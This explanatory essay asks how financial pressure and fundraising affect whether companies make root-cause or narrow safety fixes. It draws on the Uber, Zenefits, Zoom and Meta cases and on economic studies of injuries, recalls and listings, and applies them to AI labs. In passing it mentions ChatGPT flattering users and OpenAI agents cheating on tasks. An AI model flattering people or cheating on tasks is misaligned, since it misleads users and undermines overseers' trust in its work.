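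The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. The agency also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors.

Each Uber test car carried two staff until autumn 2017, when the company switched to one. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it run more test cars. Some employees had raised safety concerns about the change, according to a New York Times report cited by Fortune (2018).

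### The deadlines behind Uber's smoother ride

Streetsblog California (2018), citing the journalist Timothy Lee, reports that Uber was in a hurry to offer paid self-driving rides in Arizona by the end of 2018. Lee pointed out that cautious software brakes more often when it doesn't need to, which makes the ride safer but less comfortable.

Uber's self-driving cars were far from ready. In one week of March 2017, they averaged only two miles between what Uber counted as "bad experiences", meaning hard braking or jerks that might startle a passenger, according to CityLab (2018). A year later, Uber was still missing its target of 13 miles between human interventions, while Google's sister company Waymo had managed almost 5,600. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* adds that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing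 the self-driving unit.

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, was due to take a demonstration ride in about April 2018. Seven current and former employees told Business Insider that senior leaders were preoccupied with giving him a pleasant trip. Emergency braking was turned off partly to impress him, according to Matousek and Bort in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*. *Uber self-driving team was preparing for CEO demo before fatal crash* (l33tdawg, 2018), a repost of an Ars Technica story, reports that the self-driving unit set a target of one bad experience per ride and two days later turned off the emergency manoeuvres by email.

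No AI lab case so far has such a close documented link between a performance target and a weakened safety measure. Uber's official reason is consistent with this link, because false alarms would have spoiled the ride. But the team wanted to impress its own chief executive, Khosrowshahi, rather than investors. He may have been passing on investors' demands, since Uber was losing money and planned to list its shares in 2019, but the reporting doesn't show this.

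Uber's managers also received a warning days before the crash. Robbie Miller, who ran the company's self-driving truck operations, emailed executives that a car had been "damaged nearly every other day" in February, according to Fortune (2018). The NTSB counted only 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months, and in most of them another vehicle had hit Uber's. Miller may also have counted minor damage or damage during manual driving.

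Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months after Herzberg's death. It removed the one-second delay in stages and changed the software to keep an object's past path after changing its label and to account for jaywalkers. It also moved its radars to another frequency, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and put a second person back in each car. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

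So a much deeper repair was ready within about six months, though it may have come partly from work already under way. When tests resumed, Uber limited the cars to 25 mph. The long halt didn't deter investors either. In April 2019, Toyota, the car-parts maker Denso and SoftBank's technology fund agreed to invest $1 billion in the unit.

Uber's problem is the closest of the four to an AI lab's. Its software had learned to recognise objects partly from data, much as a language model learns its behaviour. But engineers had deliberately designed the delay, the loss of tracking history and the lack of a jaywalker category, and they could change each of these directly. OpenAI had no comparable list of settings to inspect when ChatGPT began flattering people. Uber's problem is more like that of designing a misuse filter, where a lab must also trade false alarms against missed dangers.

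### The licensing shortcut at Zenefits

Zenefits, a startup founded in 2013, gave companies free personnel software and made money when they bought health insurance through it. Its sales staff needed licences, which in California required 52 hours of online training. Fortune (2016) reported that Parker Conrad, the co-founder and chief executive, wrote a program called Macro that helped staff get around this requirement. The training software had a loophole that let employees use Macro to spend less than 52 hours on the course, according to a company memo obtained by Fortune (2016).

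In May 2015 Zenefits raised $500 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion. It was aiming for $100 million in annual recurring revenue, about five times what it had at the end of 2014. To reach that target it needed to hire many salespeople quickly, and the week or more each spent in training was a cost of delay, like $d\,m$ in the earlier formula. The target made the shortcut more valuable, but the raise didn't necessarily cause it, because any insurance seller can make money by putting people to work before they are qualified.

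Conrad resigned in February 2016. His successor, David Sacks, told staff that the company had reported Macro to the regulator, disabled it on company devices and fired the people responsible for making it and encouraging its use. Sacks later said brokers now had to complete 52 hours of continuing education. These steps addressed the cause, management's willingness to break the rules.

The California Department of Insurance announced a $7 million penalty that November, one of the largest it had ever imposed for licensing violations. *Zenefits Settles with California Insurance Regulators* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reports that the full settlement was $7.2 million, but that Zenefits might have to pay only $3.7 million because the state suspended part of the fines after the company took corrective steps. The $3.7 million is less than 1% of what Zenefits had raised the year before.

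The investors' response cost the owners far more. Business Insider's *Zenefits will pay $7 million to California* reports that Sacks renegotiated with them and cut the valuation to $2 billion. At the old valuation, $500 million bought about 11% of the company, and at the new one it would have bought 25%. Slower growth probably explains some of the fall in valuation.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in 2017 that Zenefits and Conrad had misled investors about the company's compliance with insurance rules. They paid nearly $1 million between them, without admitting or denying the findings. So the investors may have wanted very fast growth, but they hadn't knowingly accepted illegal sales to get it. A lab could likewise hide a weak safety fix from its investors, who might be angry to learn of it.

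In other respects Zenefits is a poor comparison for an AI lab. The cause of the problem was clear, because the chief executive had written the offending program himself, and the proper remedy was to make people finish the course. Zenefits is more like a lab that skips a safety test it has promised to run.

### Zoom's 90-day freeze

In December 2019, at most 10 million people a day joined meetings on the video-call service Zoom. By March 2020, with much of the world in lockdown, that number had reached 200 million. Reporters and security researchers soon found that Zoom's iPhone app sent data to Facebook and that its encryption was weaker than advertised. Strangers were also breaking into meetings to shout abuse or show pornography.

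On 1 April Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, apologised and froze new features for 90 days so engineers could work on security and privacy. SiliconANGLE's *Zoom CEO ‘deeply sorry’ after privacy issues, promises improvements* (2020) reports that he also promised tests in which experts would try to break in.

| Problem | Zoom's repair |
|---|---|
| The iPhone app sent data to Facebook | Removed Facebook's code |
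| Hosts could see who wasn't paying attention | Removed the tracking feature |
| Strangers disrupted meetings | Waiting rooms, passwords and limits on screen sharing |
| Encryption was weaker than advertised | A stronger standard, announced on 22 April |
| Zoom itself could unlock meetings | End-to-end encryption, which it began to offer in October |

Arizona State University's *April 1, 2020* (2020) summarises the changes Zoom had made by the day of the announcement. A week later, Zoom (2020) announced a council of security chiefs and hired Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, as an adviser. The new encryption came with Zoom 5.0, which Zoom (2020) described as a step in its 90-day plan.

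Some of these repairs were narrow, such as meeting passwords, which keep strangers out without changing how a company designs its product. But end-to-end encryption required new engineering, and Zoom bought a specialist firm, Keybase, in May to work on it. Zoom could have stopped much earlier if it had only wanted to quiet the press.

Zoom had been listed for a year and was growing faster than almost any other company, so investors didn't make a freeze on new features impossible. The freeze also cost Zoom little revenue, because the pandemic kept bringing in users whether or not it added features. Its revenue in the quarter to July 2020 was more than four times that of a year before. Doing nothing was risky, since New York City had told its schools to stop using Zoom. A company acting only in its own interest might well have made the same choice.

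In November 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Zoom had misled users about its encryption since at least 2016, years before the freeze. It also said that in July 2018 Zoom had secretly installed a program on Mac computers to bypass a new Safari warning, which would have required an extra click before joining a meeting. The program also removed some protection against strangers switching on users' cameras, and it stayed on the computer even after users deleted Zoom.

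That was nine months before Zoom listed its shares, so the timing fits the claim about capital as closely as Uber's does. But the FTC's case concerned deception and poor security, and no public evidence connects the workaround to the listing. Zoom settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It had to set up a security programme and submit to outside assessments, but it paid no fine. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because there was no fine.

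Zoom's engineers knew what was wrong or could quickly find out. For example, they could see which code sent data to Facebook and delete it. OpenAI also moved staff from development to safety after the Hugging Face breach, but it had no single component it could delete to stop its agents from cheating. A 90-day freeze at an AI lab would give researchers time to look for a fix, but they might not find one. It would also cost the lab more than Zoom's freeze cost Zoom if customers were choosing between labs by how good their newest models were.

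### Meta's limit on lost revenue

Companies rarely write down how much they would pay for safety, but Meta came close to doing so. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertising on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to one from February 2025, in the first half of that year the team vetting suspicious advertisers couldn't take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue.

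Meta's team could block ads only up to a revenue loss of about $135 million out of $90 billion, according to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*. Search Engine Journal quotes a manager who wrote, "Let's be cautious. We have specific revenue guardrails". The limit also included revenue from "benign" ads that the team blocked by mistake, according to Net Influencer.

Meta told Reuters that 0.15% wasn't a hard limit and, according to PPC Land, described the figure as a revenue projection. Projecting what enforcement will cost is normal budgeting, whereas a ceiling would require staff to stop when they reached it. The manager's word "guardrails" suggests a ceiling, though it is hard to tell how strictly Meta applied it without the full document. Meta's description would be fair if the team exceeded 0.15% and nobody objected.

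The $135 million was small compared with the problem. According to Meta's documents, ads with higher legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. Even if the team had made no mistakes, $135 million would have covered less than 4% of that revenue.

Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. If they estimated a 90% chance for each of 100 advertisers, banning them all would remove about 90 fraudsters and about ten honest customers. Meta's policy was to keep all 100 and charge them more for ads, to make fraud less profitable. The company says this reduced scam reports in tests. But Meta also earned more from each suspicious ad it kept showing, much as xAI could earn money from its paywall.

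The documents also show that Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, and one internal assessment concluded that revenue from risky ads would almost certainly exceed the cost of any settlement. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2025), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley estimated that scams involving Meta's platforms cost Americans more than $50 billion a year. They multiplied a government estimate of total fraud losses by one third, Meta's own estimate of the share of successful scams it was involved in. On those rough figures, a $1 billion fine would make the company's share of one year's harm ($s$ in the earlier formula) about 2%.

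Meta called the internal estimates "rough and overly-inclusive". It said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that it had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025. Such substantial efforts would be hard to explain if the company simply wanted the money. The fall in reports could mean that there were fewer scams, or that users had given up reporting them after Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports in 2023.

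A second Reuters investigation, in December 2025, covered Meta's advertisers in China. Staff who proposed closing fraudulent accounts sought assurance that growth teams wouldn't object "given the revenue impact", according to Lazarus (2025), *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*. In late 2024 Meta reinstated 4,000 suspended Chinese ad agencies. They brought in $240 million a year, about half of it from ads that broke Meta's own rules. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said Reuters had misrepresented the facts and that the company had told its teams to fight fraud harder worldwide.

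Rob Leathern, who ran this kind of work at Meta until 2019, told Lazarus that Meta could lower the violation rates by measuring how often each agency's ads broke the rules and dropping the worst agencies. If he is right, Meta understood an important cause and had a workable remedy.

Meta's case doesn't show a link to raising capital, however. Meta made a profit of more than $60 billion in 2024 and didn't need investors' money to police its ads. Mark Zuckerberg also controls most of its votes, so other shareholders couldn't have forced the limit on him.

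The lawsuits against Meta may reveal more about how the limit worked. In September 2026 Meta asked a court to dismiss a suit over scam ads, arguing that its terms of service don't promise "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). A month later Rhode Island also sued Meta, accusing it of helping to create such ads (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*).

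Meta could estimate the cost of its safety fix unusually easily. Its systems gave each advertiser a probability of fraud, and staff could estimate the revenue they would lose by lowering the threshold for a ban. An AI lab could do the same for a misuse filter by counting the paying customers it interrupts. The estimate would be harder for a model that flatters users or cheats on tasks, because the lab may not know which change would work or how it would affect the rest of the model. A lab could still cap the revenue its safety team may cost it, and the lawyers suing OpenAI over ChatGPT would want any record of such a cap.

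## Studies of financial pressure and safety across many companies

Economists can partly answer how financial pressure affects safety by comparing many companies whose finances differ. They need the comparison because no one can observe how a single company, such as Meta, would have treated fraudulent ads in 2025 under more or less pressure. Most of these studies count workplace injuries in the United States, where many employers must log them. The counts show how often injuries happened but not how companies fixed the problems, so they are only indirect evidence about the choice between narrow and root-cause fixes.

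### Earnings targets and injuries

A listed company's share price can fall sharply if its profits miss analysts' forecasts. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed executives for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, and 78% admitted to sacrificing long-term value to keep earnings smooth. The executives preferred business decisions that might do harm later, such as cutting useful spending, to adjustments that accounting rules allow.

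Graham and colleagues surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more in depth. But they had no comparison group, and a company can give up long-term value without compromising safety.

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared injuries at firms that met or just beat their earnings forecasts with injuries at firms that missed or comfortably beat them. According to a summary reposted by Metroforensics (2017), the sample was 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces at 868 firms, from 2002 to 2011. OHS Insider reports that, before adjusting for other differences, one worker in 24 was injured at firms that met or just beat their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the other firms. After adjusting for those differences, Caskey and Ozel found injury rates 5% to 15% higher when a firm met or just beat its forecast.

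Firms that comfortably beat their forecasts did not have the most injuries, as they should have if busy periods alone explained the extra injuries. The extra injuries seem more likely to come from managers who expected to fall slightly short and pushed their staff harder or cut spending. Caskey and Ozel found both heavier workloads and unusual spending cuts at these firms. However, firms were not randomly assigned to land just above their forecasts. For example, a new chief executive who is determined to hit every target might also run a more dangerous workplace for unrelated reasons.

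### Shortages of cash

A company can also neglect safety because it lacks the money. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 firms between 2002 and 2009. When a firm's debt was higher by about 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), its injury rate the next year was 5.6% higher. This increase is modest, but larger than earlier estimates of the effect of a safety inspection that ends in a fine.

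Past debt predicted injuries and future debt didn't, so injuries probably weren't causing the debt. But Cohn and Wardlaw don't call this strong evidence that debt caused injuries, since something else could have changed at the same workplaces. So they studied three events that changed how much cash some firms had for reasons unrelated to safety, and matched each affected workplace to a similar unaffected one.

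| Event | Firms affected | Estimated change in injuries for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| A 2004 tax break on foreign profits brought home | Those with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer when cash rose |
| The credit freeze of 2007 and 2008 | Those with a lot of debt due within a year | 11.9% more when cash fell |
| Oil price swings from 2002 to 2009 | Oil producers that also owned other businesses | 8.4% fewer when cash rose |

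The oil comparison excludes the oil wells. If an oil company also owns a warehouse, a higher oil price gives the company more money without changing the work in the warehouse much, so a fall in injuries there suggests that the money helped.

Each test has problems. The oil test covers 150 workplaces owned by only 19 firms. In the credit freeze test, injury trends at the two groups of workplaces already differed before the crisis. When Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces within the same industry, the tax effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero in one of their two models. The best defence of the findings is that a rival explanation would have to produce the same pattern in three unrelated events. Preventing about a tenth of injuries also took a lot of money, since one standard deviation of cash flow was nearly 15% of a firm's total assets.

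Earlier research by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small and that a firm can cut safety spending without committing a violation that an inspector would notice.

Product recalls are a closer comparison than workplace injuries, because a defective product, like a faulty chatbot, harms users rather than the company's own staff. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that firms with more debt or a higher risk of financial distress were more likely to recall products and had more frequent and more severe recalls. They checked this using two events that cut the cash flow of whole industries, and also found more recalls among firms with a lot of debt due when the financial crisis began.

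Recalls are an imperfect measure of defects because each one reflects both a failure and a decision to act on it. If indebted firms hid defects, they would have fewer recalls, so debt could increase defects by more than Kini and colleagues measured. Their result suggests that financially weak firms make more faulty products, but it doesn't show whether they repair them less thoroughly.

Quality also falls in other industries when companies are under financial pressure. *Running on Empty?* reports that heavily indebted supermarkets ran out of stock more often, apparently because they were saving cash for debt payments. Phillips and Sertsios, in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, found that airlines' service got worse when the airlines were in financial distress.

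Lenders can also cause harm by using their control rights. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that injuries rise after a firm breaks the conditions of a loan and its creditors press it to cut costs. This is better evidence of such harm than anything from the AI labs, but it concerns lenders to firms already in trouble, who are in a very different position from shareholders buying into a fast-growing lab.

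### More money and less safety in a mining boom

Richer companies are not always safer. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied American metal mining using short-term swings in world metal prices, which no single mine is likely to control. They found that rising prices substantially increased both injuries and violations of safety rules, but shocks that only increased a mine's cash flow reduced injuries.

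A higher metal price gives a mine more money for safety but also makes each hour of lost production more expensive. In the earlier formula, the higher price raises $m$, the revenue lost per week of delay. Charles and colleagues concluded that the cost of lost production generally outweighed the benefit of having more cash.

Car factories are a rougher comparison. *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry* links production in a plant running above full capacity to more than eight additional recalls, at a cost of $167 million. A manufacturer with more orders than it can handle has enough customers and, usually, enough money.

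### How Bernstein measured the effect of a listing

Listing on a stock exchange brings in cash and exposes a company to public investors at the same time, so it could help or hurt difficult long-term work. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) used patents to measure the effect on inventions.

Bernstein compared companies that listed with companies that filed to list in the same year and then withdrew. Comparing a company before and after its listing would mislead, because companies tend to list after a breakthrough, and their next inventions would probably be less impressive even if they hadn't listed. In an earlier draft, Bernstein's sample was 1,488 companies that listed and 323 that withdrew, from filings between 1985 and 2003.

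However, the companies that withdrew may have had weaker prospects. Bernstein therefore needed a factor that affected whether a company listed but was unrelated to the quality of its research. Because companies often abandon a listing when the market falls, Bernstein used the movement of the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy stock market, in the two months after each filing.

The following example is adapted from one in Bernstein's draft, with invented numbers. Without a listing, a strong company's later patents would score 10 for quality, a middling company's 8 and a weak company's 6. Listing lowers any company's score by 3. Strong companies always list, weak ones never do, and middling ones list only if the market rises.

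| Company | Market rises after filing | Market falls after filing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lists, scores 7 | Lists, scores 7 |
| Middling | Lists, scores 5 | Withdraws, scores 8 |
| Weak | Withdraws, scores 6 | Withdraws, scores 6 |
| Average score | 6 | 7 |

The listed companies average 6.3 and the others 6.7, so a simple comparison almost completely misses the damage. Comparing the columns works better. The average is one point lower when the market rises, and two thirds of companies list instead of one third. Dividing one difference by the other gives the true effect:

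$$\frac{6-7}{\tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{1}{3}}=-3$$

The real data showed a similar pattern. In the draft, a simple comparison showed almost no difference between the two groups. Bernstein's published estimate, which uses the market's movements, is that listing reduced the novelty of a company's patents by 40%, measured by how often later patents cited them. The number of patents didn't change, but companies chose more conventional projects.

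Inventors at newly listed companies were also about 18% more likely to leave, according to Andrews (2013), and the quality of patents from those who stayed fell by 48%. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new people and buying other firms. Patents they bought accounted for almost a third of their portfolios over the following five years.

The method is sensitive to error because, in the draft, a bad market lowered the chance of completing a listing by only about 11 percentage points. The estimate divides the difference in patent quality by 0.11, which multiplies both the difference and any error in it by about nine. If falling markets affected later research in some other way, the estimate could be badly wrong. Bernstein tested for this and found that market movements after a company had decided whether to list didn't predict its later patents. Even if the estimate is right, it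 applies only to companies like the middling one in the example. A company certain to list whatever the market did, as Anthropic may have been, could respond differently.

Bernstein didn't study safety, but the result is relevant because fixing the root cause of a problem in a language model is often a research project with an uncertain outcome. If going public pushes a lab towards conventional research, the lab may produce as many safety fixes as before but fewer that address root causes. In the draft, Bernstein also found a smaller decline where the chief executive chaired the board and was therefore harder for investors to remove. Anthropic's founders, who hold just over half the general votes, are at least as well protected from removal.

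The prospect of a stock market listing may encourage people to start companies and invest in them, so Bernstein (2012), in *IPOs and Innovation*, doesn't conclude that listings are bad for innovation overall.

### Fewer injuries after private-equity buyouts

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) found that workplace injuries fell after private-equity firms bought companies. These firms usually buy companies with a lot of borrowed money and aim to sell them at a profit, so the finding is evidence against the idea that investors who want high returns generally make companies less safe.

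Researchers traced workplaces belonging to 244 listed companies that private-equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007, and kept those with injury records from both before and after the buyout. They compared each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry. Injuries per employee fell by 11.1% to 15.0% relative to the comparison group. Inspectors who arrived unannounced also found fewer violations, so the companies weren't simply reporting fewer injuries.

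The new owners may have freed these companies from having to please the stock market every quarter. One former private-equity executive told Cohn and colleagues that owners sometimes planned for lower earnings in the first two years, and added, "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". Injuries fell most at companies that many analysts had followed and whose shareholders traded often. Injuries didn't change at companies that were already private, though that sample was small. In a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues linked the drop in injuries to relief from market pressure, but in the final version they call any such conclusion speculative.

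The new owners also monitored operations more closely, which could explain the improvement without any change in pressure. And private-equity firms may choose to buy companies whose problems are easy to fix.

Other research on buyouts is mostly reassuring about safety. *ILPA PCRI Roundtable 2017* summarises a study in which restaurants became cleaner and safer after buyouts, even with fewer staff. *Private Equity Buyouts and Employee Health*, which covers 56,000 Dutch employees, reports no evidence of harm to their health, although they lost income and jobs.

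*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (Bradley, Mao and Zhang) found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow. This counts against the idea that stock market attention makes companies careless. Perhaps analysts usually encourage safety by asking about it, and the harm comes mainly when a company can only just meet a forecast. Nobody seems to have tested the two effects together.

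### What a raise relieves and what it creates

A company may forgo a safety repair because it lacks the money, or because spending the money or stopping work would make it miss a financial target. A large raise relieves the shortage of money, at least for a while, but it can also create a target. Investors who value a lab at about 20 times its yearly revenue, as Anthropic's did in May 2026, expect that revenue to grow very quickly.

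The two pressures should affect repairs at different times. If shortage of money is the main problem, a lab's repairs should be worst shortly before a raise and improve afterwards. Pressure from targets could continue long after the money arrives and be worst just before the lab reports its figures. If the main problem is that demand makes every lost week expensive, as in the mining boom, a raise should make little difference.

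New cash improved safety in the tax and oil comparisons, and in the mines whose cash flow rose while the value of lost production did not. But none of that cash came from selling shares, so it brought no new investors for the companies to satisfy.

The effects also take time to appear. Debt predicted injuries for at least two years, and the improvement after buyouts appeared only in the second year. Comparing a lab's fixes in the weeks before and after a raise, the only comparison available for xAI, could therefore miss most of the raise's effect. If Anthropic's listing affects safety with a similar delay, the main effect might not appear until 2028.

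### How far the results apply to AI labs

Most of the firms in these studies were established companies whose managers often knew how to prevent injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw give the example of replacing steel cable with synthetic fibre, which costs more but is less dangerous when it snaps. An AI lab can't buy a safer model in the same way.

The research on cash shortages does not apply well to the biggest labs. In these studies, weak cash flow usually means that a firm has little to spend, but an AI lab can lose billions a year and still have plenty of investors' money in the bank. Anthropic had $131 billion when it published its prospectus. Character.AI, which was losing money every month and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, looks much more like the cash-short firms Cohn and Wardlaw studied. However, the larger labs' long contracts for computing power resemble debt and could matter a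 great deal if growth slowed.

Private labs have growth targets rather than quarterly forecasts from stock market analysts. In late 2025, for example, OpenAI aimed to raise daily users by 5% within about two months. Growth targets may create less pressure, because a company can quietly abandon an internal goal more easily than a public forecast. Anthropic, however, now has to deal with public forecasts.

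The mining study is probably the best guide to the leading labs, because demand for their products is rising fast and a lost week costs them more each year. It supports the concern about commercial pressure, but suggests that the pressure comes more from the value of the market than from selling shares.

Even if these results applied fully to AI labs, the effect would be hard to detect from individual cases. Suppose labs choose narrow fixes for 50% of failures when no raise is near, and a raise increases that by a tenth, to 55%. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 1,560 failures near a raise, and as many at other times, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but METR's list of incidents at the major developers has only 44.
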